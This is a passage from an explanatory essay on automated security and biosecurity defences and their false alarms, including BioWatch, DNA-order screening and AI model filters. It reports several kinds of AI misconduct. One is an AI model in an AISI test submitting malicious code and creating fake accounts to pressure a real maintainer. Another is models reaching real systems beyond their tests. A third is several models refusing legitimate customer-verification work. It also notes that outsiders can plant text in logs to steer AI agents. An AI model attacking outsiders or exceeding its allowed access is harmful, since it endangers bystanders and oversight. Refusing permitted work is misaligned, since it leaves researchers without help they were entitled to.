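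### Reviewers who see mostly correct answers

Glasswing's figures show what a human reviewer is up against. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, carefully examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical:

| Result of the check | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and as serious as the model's rating implied | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
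| Not a real flaw | 165 | 9.4% |

A reviewer who accepted every finding would be right nine times in ten about whether a flaw existed, a record that encourages automation bias. But they would also overrate the urgency of more than a quarter of the findings and waste time on the tenth that weren't real flaws. VulnCheck also found that Claude and the software's maintainers disagreed about severity. It suspected that Claude was making a generic judgement without expert instructions, but Anthropic had not published the detailed scores needed to check this.

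The firms caught these errors because they reproduced each flaw before accepting it, which takes skill and time. Anthropic had skipped this step for 1,129 other findings because maintainers asked to receive them directly, so those findings carried the model's own severity ratings. The results show how often the model was wrong when experts looked closely, but not how often a tired maintainer approves a bad patch.

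Overworked reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a report that describes a real flaw. Anthropic says maintainers face a deluge of low-quality bug reports written by AI, and someone who has read fifty worthless reports may assume the next one is worthless too. Brown had the same worry about nuclear warnings in 1980. More accurate reports would help, and Cloudflare, an internet company and Glasswing partner, considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. But reviewers get less practice at catching a model's errors when it makes fewer of them.

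### Attackers who supply the evidence

An intruder on a network can deliberately create the kind of misleading signals that Iran Air 655 gave off by accident. In the simplest version, which predates AI, anyone who knows a user's login name can type wrong passwords until the website locks the real user out. An attacker could exploit an automatic defence that isolates machines in a similar way, but on a larger scale. If the attacker made a healthy server look infected, the defence might switch it off, causing an outage without the attacker having to break into the server.

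Attackers can also use false signals to wear people down. If they set off many harmless alarms, the staff may raise the detector's threshold or ignore its output. An AI agent that reads logs and messages is also vulnerable because outsiders write some of that text and may try to influence the agent's conclusions. Some false evidence may be accidental. SANS tells defenders to prepare for large numbers of hallucinated artefacts, meaning material that an AI system has made up.

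SANS recommends that defenders plant fake accounts, passwords and servers across a network, because AI attackers cannot easily tell them from real ones. Legitimate users almost never have a reason to use a fake password, so an alarm from one is far more likely to be right than an alarm about an unusual login. This makes it a much safer basis for an automatic block, provided that the company's own software does not set off the traps.

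### Harm outside the defended network

An AI system that can defend a network can also damage other people's computers. During a test by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

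According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The models were playing the attacker in these tests, so the incidents do not show how often a defensive agent would go out of bounds. They do suggest that telling a model to stay within bounds is a poor substitute for blocking its network access to outside systems. A defensive agent also needs such network restrictions if it tests flaws by exploiting them, or traces an attack back to a computer whose owner may be another victim.

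### Safeguards

The NCSC advises defenders to judge how risky an automated action is by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Applied to some common actions, these criteria might lead to the following rules:

| Action | Likely cost of a mistake | How quickly staff can undo it | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a user log in again | A minute of one person's time | At once | Automatic |
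| Isolate an office laptop | One person's work | In minutes, if a management link stays open | Automatic, then prompt human review |
| Isolate a hospital's records server | Delays to many patients' care | In minutes, though some harm may already have occurred | Human approval |
| Send a patch to every customer | Possibly all of their machines | In days, if the machines cannot start | Human approval, then a staged rollout |

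The management link matters because McAfee could not send a repair to computers that its own software had taken offline. Automatic blocks could also expire after an hour unless a person renewed them, which would limit the damage from a mistaken block when nobody is available to correct it. However, an intruder could wait out the hour, so an expiring block is useful mainly for prompting a person to investigate.

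Exempting critical machines from automatic action prevents the worst mistakes, such as cutting off the computers that run an intensive care unit. But attackers can learn from the exemptions where they can work undisturbed. Exempt machines therefore need stronger ordinary protection than the machines around them, and someone on call at all hours who can approve a block quickly.

Organisations can lower the risk further by letting AI look for problems without letting it change anything. A mistaken finding then wastes an engineer's time but doesn't disconnect anyone. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to search a staging version of its own research platform, a copy where staff try out changes. The models found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and the institute fixed them.

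For some repairs, mathematical proof can replace part of the testing, because a proof covers every input of the kind it describes, not just the particular inputs a test tries. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the work uncovered bugs that had escaped detection for years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), far more than anyone could read.

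Nobody has to read the proofs a model writes, because a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense while writing a proof, since the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgement or a reviewer's patience, so automation bias has little effect. The difficult part becomes stating the right property to prove.

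In the October work, the property was that a program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 OSS-Fuzz test entry points, and only for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V computer running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A proof of this kind for CrowdStrike's sensor could have ruled out the faulty memory read behind the 2024 outage. Such a proof would not have helped McAfee, whose software quarantined the wrong file without crashing. The image viewer that rejects every captioned picture would also satisfy the property.

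Someone who knows what a program is for therefore still has to approve its patches, but this need not be slow. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers to confirm a reported flaw and release a repair.

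## BioWatch: false alarms from a network built to detect airborne pathogens

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run in American cities since 2003. It is meant to detect a biological attack before people fall ill, so that officials can hand out antibiotics. BioWatch takes no action of its own. Laboratory staff test the samples, and officials decide how to respond to a positive result. From 2003 to 2014, laboratories declared 149 positive results, none of which came from an attack.

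President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, after letters containing anthrax had infected 22 people and killed five in 2001. DHS had samplers in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. Major General Stephen Reeves, who oversaw the deployment, doubted that it could reliably detect anything smaller than a mass spraying from a crop duster. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) that in senior-level discussions "the issue of efficacy really wasn't on the table".

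### From filter to conference call

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how about 600 samplers led to a decision:

1. A sampler draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours.
2. A technician takes the filter to a public health laboratory, which can take 4 hours.
3. Laboratory staff spend up to 8 hours testing it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. They run one screening test for each of five dangerous agents. If one is positive, they run more tests for other stretches of that agent's DNA.
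4. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch actionable result".
5. A local committee of health officials and emergency responders assesses the result. A national conference call with federal agencies usually follows an hour or two after the committee's own call.

Bacteria that land on a filter at the start of the day are detected up to 36 hours later, and those that land at the end about 12 hours later. The calls let people compare an alarm with other evidence before anyone takes drastic action, as the missile-warning conferences of the Cold War did.

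### Rabbit fever and its relatives

All 149 results came from tests for two kinds of bacteria. Some were for *Brucella*, which mainly affects cattle and which DHS stopped testing for in March 2008. Most were for *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever. Scientists attribute the tularaemia results to a harmless relative that lives in the environment and shares some of the DNA the tests looked for. Before BioWatch, nobody had a reason to find out how common such relatives were. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Pentagon working group had begun measuring how often certain germs appear in nature, but the Bush administration disbanded it.

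The dangerous bacterium also lives in soil and water and infects about 200 Americans a year, so some filters may have caught it. Nobody established whether it caused the first alarms, in Houston in October 2003.

GAO's yearly figures range from 4 results in 2005 to 31 in 2007 and total 87 by the end of 2008. The Los Angeles Times counted only 56 false alarms over the same years. GAO's total is probably higher because DHS declares a separate result for each sampler, so an incident involving three samplers, like the one in Houston, counts at least three times.

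The tests rarely gave a false result on any one filter. With 600 samplers and one filter a day from each, laboratories would test about 219,000 filters a year, so even 31 positives would be only about one in 7,000. But attacks are so rare that false results would still far outnumber real ones. If a real attack happened once every 20 years and BioWatch was certain to catch it, the average of 12 false results a year would mean about 250 false results for every real one.

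### Two meanings of "false"

In February 2004, a few months after the Houston alarms, DHS official Charles McQueary told Congress, "We have yet to have our first false alarm." In 2012 the department's chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, said that "there has never been a false positive result." Documents obtained by the Los Angeles Times (2012) contradicted his claim. DHS argued that every positive test had detected genetic material that was actually present. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called the same results false positives.

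Both descriptions can be accurate, because they answer different questions:

| What the filter caught | Did the DNA match? | Was the dangerous species there? | Was there an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless relative | Yes | No | No |
| The dangerous bacterium, from soil or an animal | Yes | Yes | No |
| The dangerous bacterium, released by an attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

McQueary argued that nobody can tell a machine to detect only the bacteria that come from a terrorist. That is a fair defence if the Houston samplers caught the dangerous bacterium living naturally. It is much weaker if they caught a relative, because the tests were supposed to identify one particular species and reacted to another. That would be a false positive even in the narrow technical sense, which GAO defines as a positive result when the dangerous agent is absent. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a stadium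 needs to know whether there has been an attack, and none of the 149 positive results came from one.

### Near misses at public events

The Los Angeles Times found that, as of July 2012, state and local health officials had never ordered an evacuation or distributed emergency medicine because of a BioWatch result. They had come close during the 2002 Winter Olympics, before the programme officially existed, when a sample from a prototype at Salt Lake City's airport tested positive for anthrax four times. Utah's governor, Mike Leavitt, was ready to close the airport, but waited three and a half hours for a last round of tests, which was negative. A year later, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, was surprised to learn that nobody had formally studied the incident. It warned that a nationwide network of such sensors was "not realistic".

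The hardest decision came in Denver on 28 August 2008, the last day of the Democratic National Convention. Shortly before 9 a.m., Colorado's health officials learned that a BioWatch sampler at the site had tested positive for tularaemia. Barack Obama was due to speak to 80,000 people that night. The state's own samplers had found nothing, and hospitals reported no unusual illness. Federal technicians were ready to take more samples, but they would have worn protective suits, and Ned Calonge, the state's chief medical officer, thought the sight of them would derail the convention.

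Scores of officials joined the conference call, including some from the White House and the Secret Service. When Colorado proposed to send its own staff without conspicuous protective gear, nobody on the call would endorse the plan. "Everybody was frozen," recalled Chris Lindley, who led the state's response. The officials had a great deal of expertise, but they left the state to make the decision and take the blame for any mistake. Colorado's workers found no pathogen in the soil or water, and Lindley closed the case at 3 p.m. The Secret Service had put the sampler 12 yards from a tree that attracted squirrels, which can carry tularaemia.

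Some alarms caused trouble without becoming actionable results. At the 2008 Super Bowl in Arizona, air collected during the first half tested positive for anthrax, and officials held a conference call at 2 a.m. before learning it was another false alarm. Anthrax does not appear among GAO's 149 actionable results, so the laboratory's further tests presumably ruled it out. The human check worked in the sense that nobody evacuated a stadium or medicated a crowd unnecessarily.

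### Hours lost and trust lost

The same check would also have delayed the response to a real attack. Many of the people exposed in an anthrax attack would become critically ill within two days, according to a 2012 technical analysis cited in a DHS funding notice, *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*. If the laboratory needs 36 hours to produce a result, that leaves about 12 hours, and a discussion as long as Denver's would use half of them.

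In September 2005, samplers on and near the National Mall in Washington indicated tularaemia after a weekend when tens of thousands of people had gone there for a book festival and an anti-war protest. Federal officials debated for days whether to quarantine the Mall. They feared a panic, so they did not ask doctors to watch for symptoms. CDC scientists began alerting hospitals six days after the first results, by which time many visitors had gone home. DHS later said that the findings had not met its standard for declaring an alert.

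Houston's health director wanted to question hospitals in detail, but DHS said not to tell doctors and nurses what to look for. This secrecy seems to me the worst part of the arrangement. Asking doctors to look out for a treatable disease takes little effort, and officials can withdraw the request the next day. By ruling it out, they left themselves few options between doing nothing and a very public emergency. A lack of patients in the first days is also weak evidence that there was no attack, since BioWatch is meant to warn of one before symptoms appear.

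Faster detection helps only if the response is also fast. GAO cites a model of an anthrax attack in which detecting the attack in two days and then taking ten days to hand out medicine led to more deaths than detecting it in five days and taking two days to hand out medicine. A city that pays for faster sensors by cutting the staff who would distribute antibiotics could therefore have more deaths in an attack.

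Repeated false alarms made officials even less willing to act. Jeffrey Stiefel, who then ran BioWatch, said in 2005 that if a city hears of a biological event that did not happen, "you no longer trust that system, and the system is useless". Calonge later said, "I can't find anyone in my peer group who believes in BioWatch." In November 2011 CDC officials told White House aides that they would not rush medicine to a city unless further sampling confirmed the warning.

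Officials' scepticism was reasonable, given that the network produced about 12 false positives a year and no true ones. It becomes dangerous if they remain equally sceptical after the tests improve, or if they treat a large cluster of positives as they would a single one.

Health officials quoted in CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012) thought the programme was far from perfect but not ready to be scrapped. DHS said the alarms gave agencies a chance to practise working together. An opinion article in The Hill reports that Seattle's BioWatch committees were the only place where the city's health and safety leaders met regularly, and credits that group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States. Those relationships are valuable, but a city could hold the meetings without the false alarms.

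### Better tests, at a price

In 2011 and 2012, DHS tried to reduce false positives by tightening the rule for calling a PCR test positive and adopting new screening tests that detected different stretches of DNA. In December 2012 it also added tests that distinguished harmful species of *Francisella* from harmless ones. Actionable results fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011 and 5 in 2012, and there were none in 2013 or 2014.

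GAO did not analyse whether the changes had caused the fall, and noted that the numbers had always varied widely. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Even if false results had continued to occur independently at four a year, the lowest earlier annual rate, the probability of two years without any would be about 1 in 3,000.

The stricter rule makes the test less sensitive. PCR roughly doubles the DNA in each round, and the rule limits how many rounds can pass before a test counts as negative. With three fewer rounds, for example, a filter would need about eight times as much DNA to test positive. A 2015 National Academies report cited by GAO also warned that false positives cannot be permanently eliminated, because bacteria evolve and new relatives keep appearing.

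Nobody knows how many attacks BioWatch would miss. Testers cannot release live pathogens in a city, so they rely on sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said the network could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that DHS had never combined its test results with its computer models to check this. DHS replied that it already estimated what fraction of a population the network covered, but GAO said this did not show which attacks the network would detect.

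### A laboratory in a box

DHS had meanwhile been trying to replace the daily filter rounds with Generation 3, a machine that would collect and test air and report the results automatically every four to six hours. Buying and running it would have cost about $3.1 billion over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times. GAO reported in 2012 that DHS had chosen the technology before defining what it needed. The Los Angeles Times (2012) wrote of that review that no official could describe how the department had decided Generation 3 was justified.

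One of the two competing machines failed to meet requirements and was withdrawn from the trials. The other had problems in Chicago, which DHS traced to petrochemicals near highways and brake dust in subway stations. It detected agents only when there were hundreds of thousands of organisms per cubic metre of air over six hours, although most of the target pathogens can cause illness at much lower levels. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, said it had fixed a fault that made the machine's performance inconsistent.

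More frequent testing could also have produced more false alarms. If machines running six to eight tests a day had erred as often per test as the laboratories did between 2003 and 2014, false results would have risen from 12 a year to between 75 and 100. Health officials at a National Academies workshop said they would need complete confidence in a system that reported results without human interpretation. Congress's appropriations committees removed the $40 million that DHS requested for Generation 3 in 2012, according to ASIS International's *The State of Bioterrorism Surveillance* (2013). DHS cancelled Generation 3 in April 2014.

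In the next attempt, BioDetection 21, a sensor would monitor the air continuously for anything unusual, and an alarm would lead to an air sample and a quick test on the spot. DHS planned to install as many as 9,000 devices by 2025, but tests at an Army site in 2018 found critical problems with their ability to detect the agents an attacker might use, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. DHS later paused the programme until it had assessed what capabilities it needed, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

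### BioWatch in 2026

The old method has therefore outlasted both intended replacements. DHS's April 2026 funding notice describes samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Staff still take the filters to a laboratory for PCR after 24 hours of sampling. The network shrank from about 600 samplers in 2015 to 400 by October 2023 (Government Executive, 2023). The 2026 notice offered up to $10 million for field work in 17 places until 31 July 2026, with later funding subject to availability.

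The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which ran BioWatch, no longer exists. Congress's 2026 spending act for DHS divided its work among other parts of the department. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), a post on a chemical-security blog, Patrick Coyle predicts that this work will carry less weight under a coordinator than under an assistant secretary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, moves $83.7 million for a "Biological Support Program" to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. This program is probably BioWatch under another name, since BioWatch received a similar sum, nearly $87 million, in 2015. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would re-create the office inside the government's cybersecurity agency and continue to fund BioWatch, according to AFCEA, an association for defence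 communications specialists.

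## AI in biosecurity: screening DNA orders, filtering AI models and early warning

BioWatch can detect a pathogen only after somebody has released it. Two other defences aim to stop people from making one. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order, and AI developers block some questions about biology. A third defence, like BioWatch, is meant to give early warning, and uses AI to look for signs of outbreaks in sewage or medical records.

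These systems are unlikely to kill a bystander within seconds, as an air defence battery can. A false positive usually means a researcher waits for a gene or an answer, and perhaps a treatment reaches patients later, but nobody holds an inquiry into such delays. There are also usually hours or days to decide, so speed alone is a weaker reason than in air defence for leaving people out of the decision.

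### What a DNA company checks

Laboratories order DNA by sending a company a sequence of letters, each standing for a nucleotide, one of the molecule's building blocks. The company makes the molecule and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this step as the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital design into something physical, whether a person or an AI designed it.

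A company that screens DNA orders makes two checks. Software first compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer. They confirm that the customer works at the institution named in the order, search sanctions lists, and look for publications or patents that would explain the purchase. They may also ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. A person then decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more information. Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, explain that members of the main industry consortium supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories.

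Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, measured how often a sequence check finds something. They ran SecureDNA, a free automated system they had built, on more than 150,000 real orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. Over 99% passed. The rest fell into five groups:

| What the order matched | Share of orders | SecureDNA's advice |
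|---|---|---|
| An unregulated virus that infects people | 0.455% | Alert only |
| A harmless sequence from a regulated microbe | 0.133% | Alert only |
| A controlled virus or possible pandemic virus | 0.207% | Refuse unless authorised |
| A toxin, or a gene that could make a milder microbe dangerous | 0.046% | Refuse unless authorised |
| An unregulated relative of a controlled virus | 0.019% | Refuse, wrongly |

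The last group contained 30 orders, or about one in 5,000, all for virus strains missing from the public database that SecureDNA uses to recognise harmless sequences. The team found no controlled sequences in the orders that SecureDNA had missed. At the current global rate of DNA synthesis, the team expects about four wrong refusals a day and about 50 requests from laboratories with a good reason to order controlled DNA.

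By these figures, the screening was right about the DNA in 93% of the refusals. But the orders were for biological research and data storage, and *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide for policymakers from the think tank IFP, reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. The two meanings of "false" that confused the argument over BioWatch apply here too. A correct match doesn't show what the buyer intends, so the customer check has to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

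### Fifteen minutes of checking, or one

Checking customers also costs more than checking sequences. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates of £73 for checking the customer behind a flagged order and £0.53 for checking the sequence. Averaged over all gene-length orders, customer checks cost £0.95 per order, which implies that about 1.3% of orders need one. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 per flagged order but notes that some companies report $20.

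Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the searching. They paired profiles of 41 real researchers with simulated orders, then had five AI models and two people verify details such as each customer's employer and email address. The people took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04. With the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each check took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, including the time a person spent reading the AI's report and deciding about the order. The model was right about whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the people.

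Much of the saving comes from how little time the reviewer spends, which was about 1.2 minutes. Each report contains four verdicts. If errors are independent, the share of reports with at least one wrong verdict is:

1 − 0.902⁴ ≈ 34%

A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on a report, and has found most verdicts correct, could easily develop automation bias. Acelas and colleagues timed the final decisions but did not score them, so it is unclear whether a reviewer would catch the mistakes. The human comparison was also weak because the two people were co-authors with no special training for the task. In a small extra test with an invented customer, all ten AI set-ups noticed most of the warning signs, but eight mistook the customer's false employer for a real company.

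Delays fall hardest on honest customers with little online presence, such as students, technicians, secretive start-ups and researchers in poorer countries. Their work is no more dangerous than anyone else's, but a search for publications finds less evidence that they are legitimate. The study probably understates the problem because every researcher in it had some public record.

### Moving the expert's decision earlier

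Acelas and colleagues insist that a person should make the final decision on each order, but Baum and colleagues want to do without expert review of individual orders. Older screening tools look for approximate matches, which produces ambiguous results that an expert has to resolve. SecureDNA leaves far fewer doubtful cases because it looks for exact matches with short stretches that occur only in controlled sequences, or in variants of them that would probably still work. The case for doing without expert review is even stronger for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, because no screening expert is present there.

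Under this plan, people would still make the decision, but they would make it before an order is placed. A biosafety officer would approve the pathogens a laboratory may work with, and an electronic exemption would then let its members' orders through. The officer could take several days to review the laboratory's research plan, whereas someone reviewing a flagged order has a customer waiting.

This is a good case for removing a person from the individual decision, because wrong refusals are rare and reversible and the biosafety officer can correct them. But the case depends on the officer having time to think. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's developers, expects new American rules to give biosafety officers much more work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. An overworked officer who approves every exemption would be a worse safeguard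 than a careful reviewer of orders, because one approval can cover many purchases.

Shortening the list of suspicious sequences would also reduce the work. In *Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, Godbold, Ternus and colleagues argue that a non-viral sequence should count as "of concern" only if published research has shown that its closest match has a harmful function. They want to avoid criteria as broad as those that led Patriot to misclassify the Tornado. But under narrower criteria, a harmful gene would pass if nobody had yet published what it does.

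### Redesigned proteins that the tools missed

AI can increase that cost by designing proteins that work like known ones but have unfamiliar sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI to generate altered versions of proteins of concern and found that screening software failed to detect thousands of them.

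The team then worked with the software's makers to update it. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The altered proteins existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

Researchers found the weakness and vendors repaired it without waiting for an attack, as in the best outcomes in computer security. But the 97% figure doesn't measure how many harmless orders the updated software flags. Companies need to know that too, because at £73 a check, each additional percentage point of orders flagged would add 73p to the average cost of an order.

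Baum and colleagues expect protein design to make screening gradually less effective. SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind, might help. It marks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. A screening company could use the mark to trace where a design came from, but a missing mark, like a missing IFF reply, would prove little, because many proteins will come from tools that don't add one.

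### The rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that turns voluntary screening into a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the American standards agency, will test the screening tools. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

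A benchtop synthesiser will have to refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised. Building in this rule is easier to justify for a synthesiser than it would have been for the Tor missile system that shot down flight 752. A synthesiser that loses its connection delays an experiment, while a missile system that cannot fire could leave people undefended. The policy also permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

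Errors will have more serious consequences for researchers than before. Screening tools will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. If screening tools worldwide reported every kind of match in SecureDNA's results, the authorities would receive roughly 170 reports a day, nearly all about legitimate work. People could read that many reports, but a researcher whose order was legitimate will need a quick way to clear up the report.

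The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law covering every supplier. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by researchers, technologists and former officials, called for mandatory screening. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out in time.

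Britain still relies on guidance from October 2024, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, although IFP says the government has named mandatory screening a priority. The European Union does not legally require screening. The European Commission proposed a requirement in its Biotech Act in December 2025, but the act was still a draft in July 2026. US market access and grants may have some effect on screening abroad before such laws are in place. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening without a treaty, and IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

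RAND's study is one of the few attempts to put a price on delayed research. It counts projects that screening would slow down, change, stop or drive out of the EU, and compares those losses and the costs of compliance with the harm that screening would prevent:

| Policy for the EU | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
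| Screening required by law | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that a legal requirement to screen DNA orders would return about €6 for every €1 spent. The estimate depends on guesses about the probability of pandemics and attacks, and RAND could not fully price the long-term effects on innovation. RAND also assumes that about a quarter of the total risk comes from accidents in laboratories already approved to handle dangerous pathogens, which screening would not prevent. Still, the estimated benefit is large enough that delays are a better reason to make checks faster than to have none.

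### Filters on AI models

An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions, and can also add a classifier, a separate program that scores the question and the answer and stops the exchange if the score passes a threshold. Both safeguards act within seconds, without a person reviewing the exchange first. A scientist developing a vaccine asks many of the same questions as someone planning an attack, so a strict filter will also stop some scientists.

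Acelas and colleagues ran into this problem while testing whether AI could check that customers ordering dangerous DNA sequences had a legitimate reason. They had to leave out OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet because these models frequently refused the task, citing biosecurity concerns. One safeguard against biological misuse was therefore obstructing another. Like Hugging Face's staff, the researchers turned to other models, including Chinese ones. The models that accepted the task did it well, so the researchers lost little. They did not report how often the excluded models refused, or whether training or a classifier caused the refusals.

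An AI model's average rate of wrong refusals can be low even when the rate for a small group of users is much higher. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers had cut the success rate of automated attempts to get past its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to be statistically significant. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, 38% of biology conversations would end in a wrong refusal. Measuring the effect on working biologists therefore requires a separate figure.

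Developers argue that strict filters are justified because a scientist who is wrongly refused can ask a colleague, read a paper or apply for wider access, but a developer cannot take back dangerous instructions that someone has already read. Developers also know much less than a DNA company about who is asking, since chat users don't provide a delivery address or a biosafety approval. IFP expects AI to let many more people carry out advanced biological work before vaccines and other protections are ready, which would make even a temporary barrier valuable. Filters and DNA checks also make mistakes for different reasons, so each may stop someone the other has missed.

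The possible harm is also enormous. Baum and colleagues put the direct and indirect deaths from covid at more than 20 million. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 0.38% of a million conversations a day, or 3,800, and each refusal wastes half an hour. That adds up to about 690,000 hours a year, or the working time of roughly 400 people. If the filter lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by one in a million, it would save 20 lives a year on average, with 20 years of work lost for each life saved. If it lowered the chance by one in 10,000, it would save 2,000 lives a year, with about ten weeks of work lost for each.

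Many people would accept the first trade-off, and most would think the second excellent. But nobody can measure how much a filter reduces the risk, and the calculation leaves out lives lost because a treatment came late. The developers' argument is convincing for filters that block questions closely related to making or spreading a pathogen. It is much weaker for filters that block a question just because it mentions a pathogen, which may be why some models refused to check customers.

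Having a person review each blocked exchange would be impractical. At five minutes each, the 3,800 wrong refusals alone would take 317 hours a day, and strangers would be reading private conversations about unpublished research. People can be more useful in deciding which users should face looser filters. OpenAI announced a special access programme for vetted life-science customers in August 2025, and Acelas and colleagues suggest that their AI-assisted checks could help vet applicants for such programmes. The programmes would then favour well-known institutions over students and new companies, as the DNA checks do, unless developers gave applicants another way to prove who they were.

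### Early warning from sewage and clinics

Health agencies can look for outbreaks by testing sewage for genetic material from pathogens, or by checking medical records for unusual clusters of symptoms. AI can compare large numbers of samples or records with what is normal for the place and season and flag the exceptions. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as one part of a national defence that also includes preparing for attacks, responding to them and tracing their source.

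The low base rate causes as much trouble for early warning as it did for BioWatch. If software checked 1,000 places a day and each check had a 0.1% chance of a false positive, officials would get an average of one false alarm a day. Requiring a second positive sample the next day would cut that to about one in three years, but only if the two errors were independent. Often they would not be, because if a harmless relative of a pathogen causes a false positive in sewage on Monday, it will probably still be there on Tuesday. Patients with matching symptoms would be better confirmation, although there may not be any early in an outbreak.

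How long officials can safely wait depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days, a day's delay means 26% more infections, and a week's delay means five times as many. Waiting a day for a second test is therefore usually sensible, but the six days that passed before scientists began alerting Washington's hospitals in 2005 would be very harmful in an epidemic like that.

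Software could reasonably take the first steps without human approval, such as ordering another sample or requesting that nearby doctors test for a particular disease, because these are reversible. The case for letting it close schools or give medicine to healthy people without approval is weak, because a mistake could do far more harm than waiting a few hours for a person to decide.

Some proposals would also have AI design a vaccine or drug within days of an outbreak, but design is already among the fastest steps. Moderna settled the sequence of its covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome in January 2020, but the American regulator did not authorise the vaccine until December. IFP notes that even the fastest vaccine rollout in history left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage, and that approvals and public attitudes can delay a response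 for years. Faster design would save the most time if testing, manufacturing and distribution also sped up, but rushing the tests brings its own danger.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of swine flu. Tests showed that the virus had spread to other recruits. Health officials feared another pandemic like the one in 1918, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October, although the virus had not spread beyond the base.

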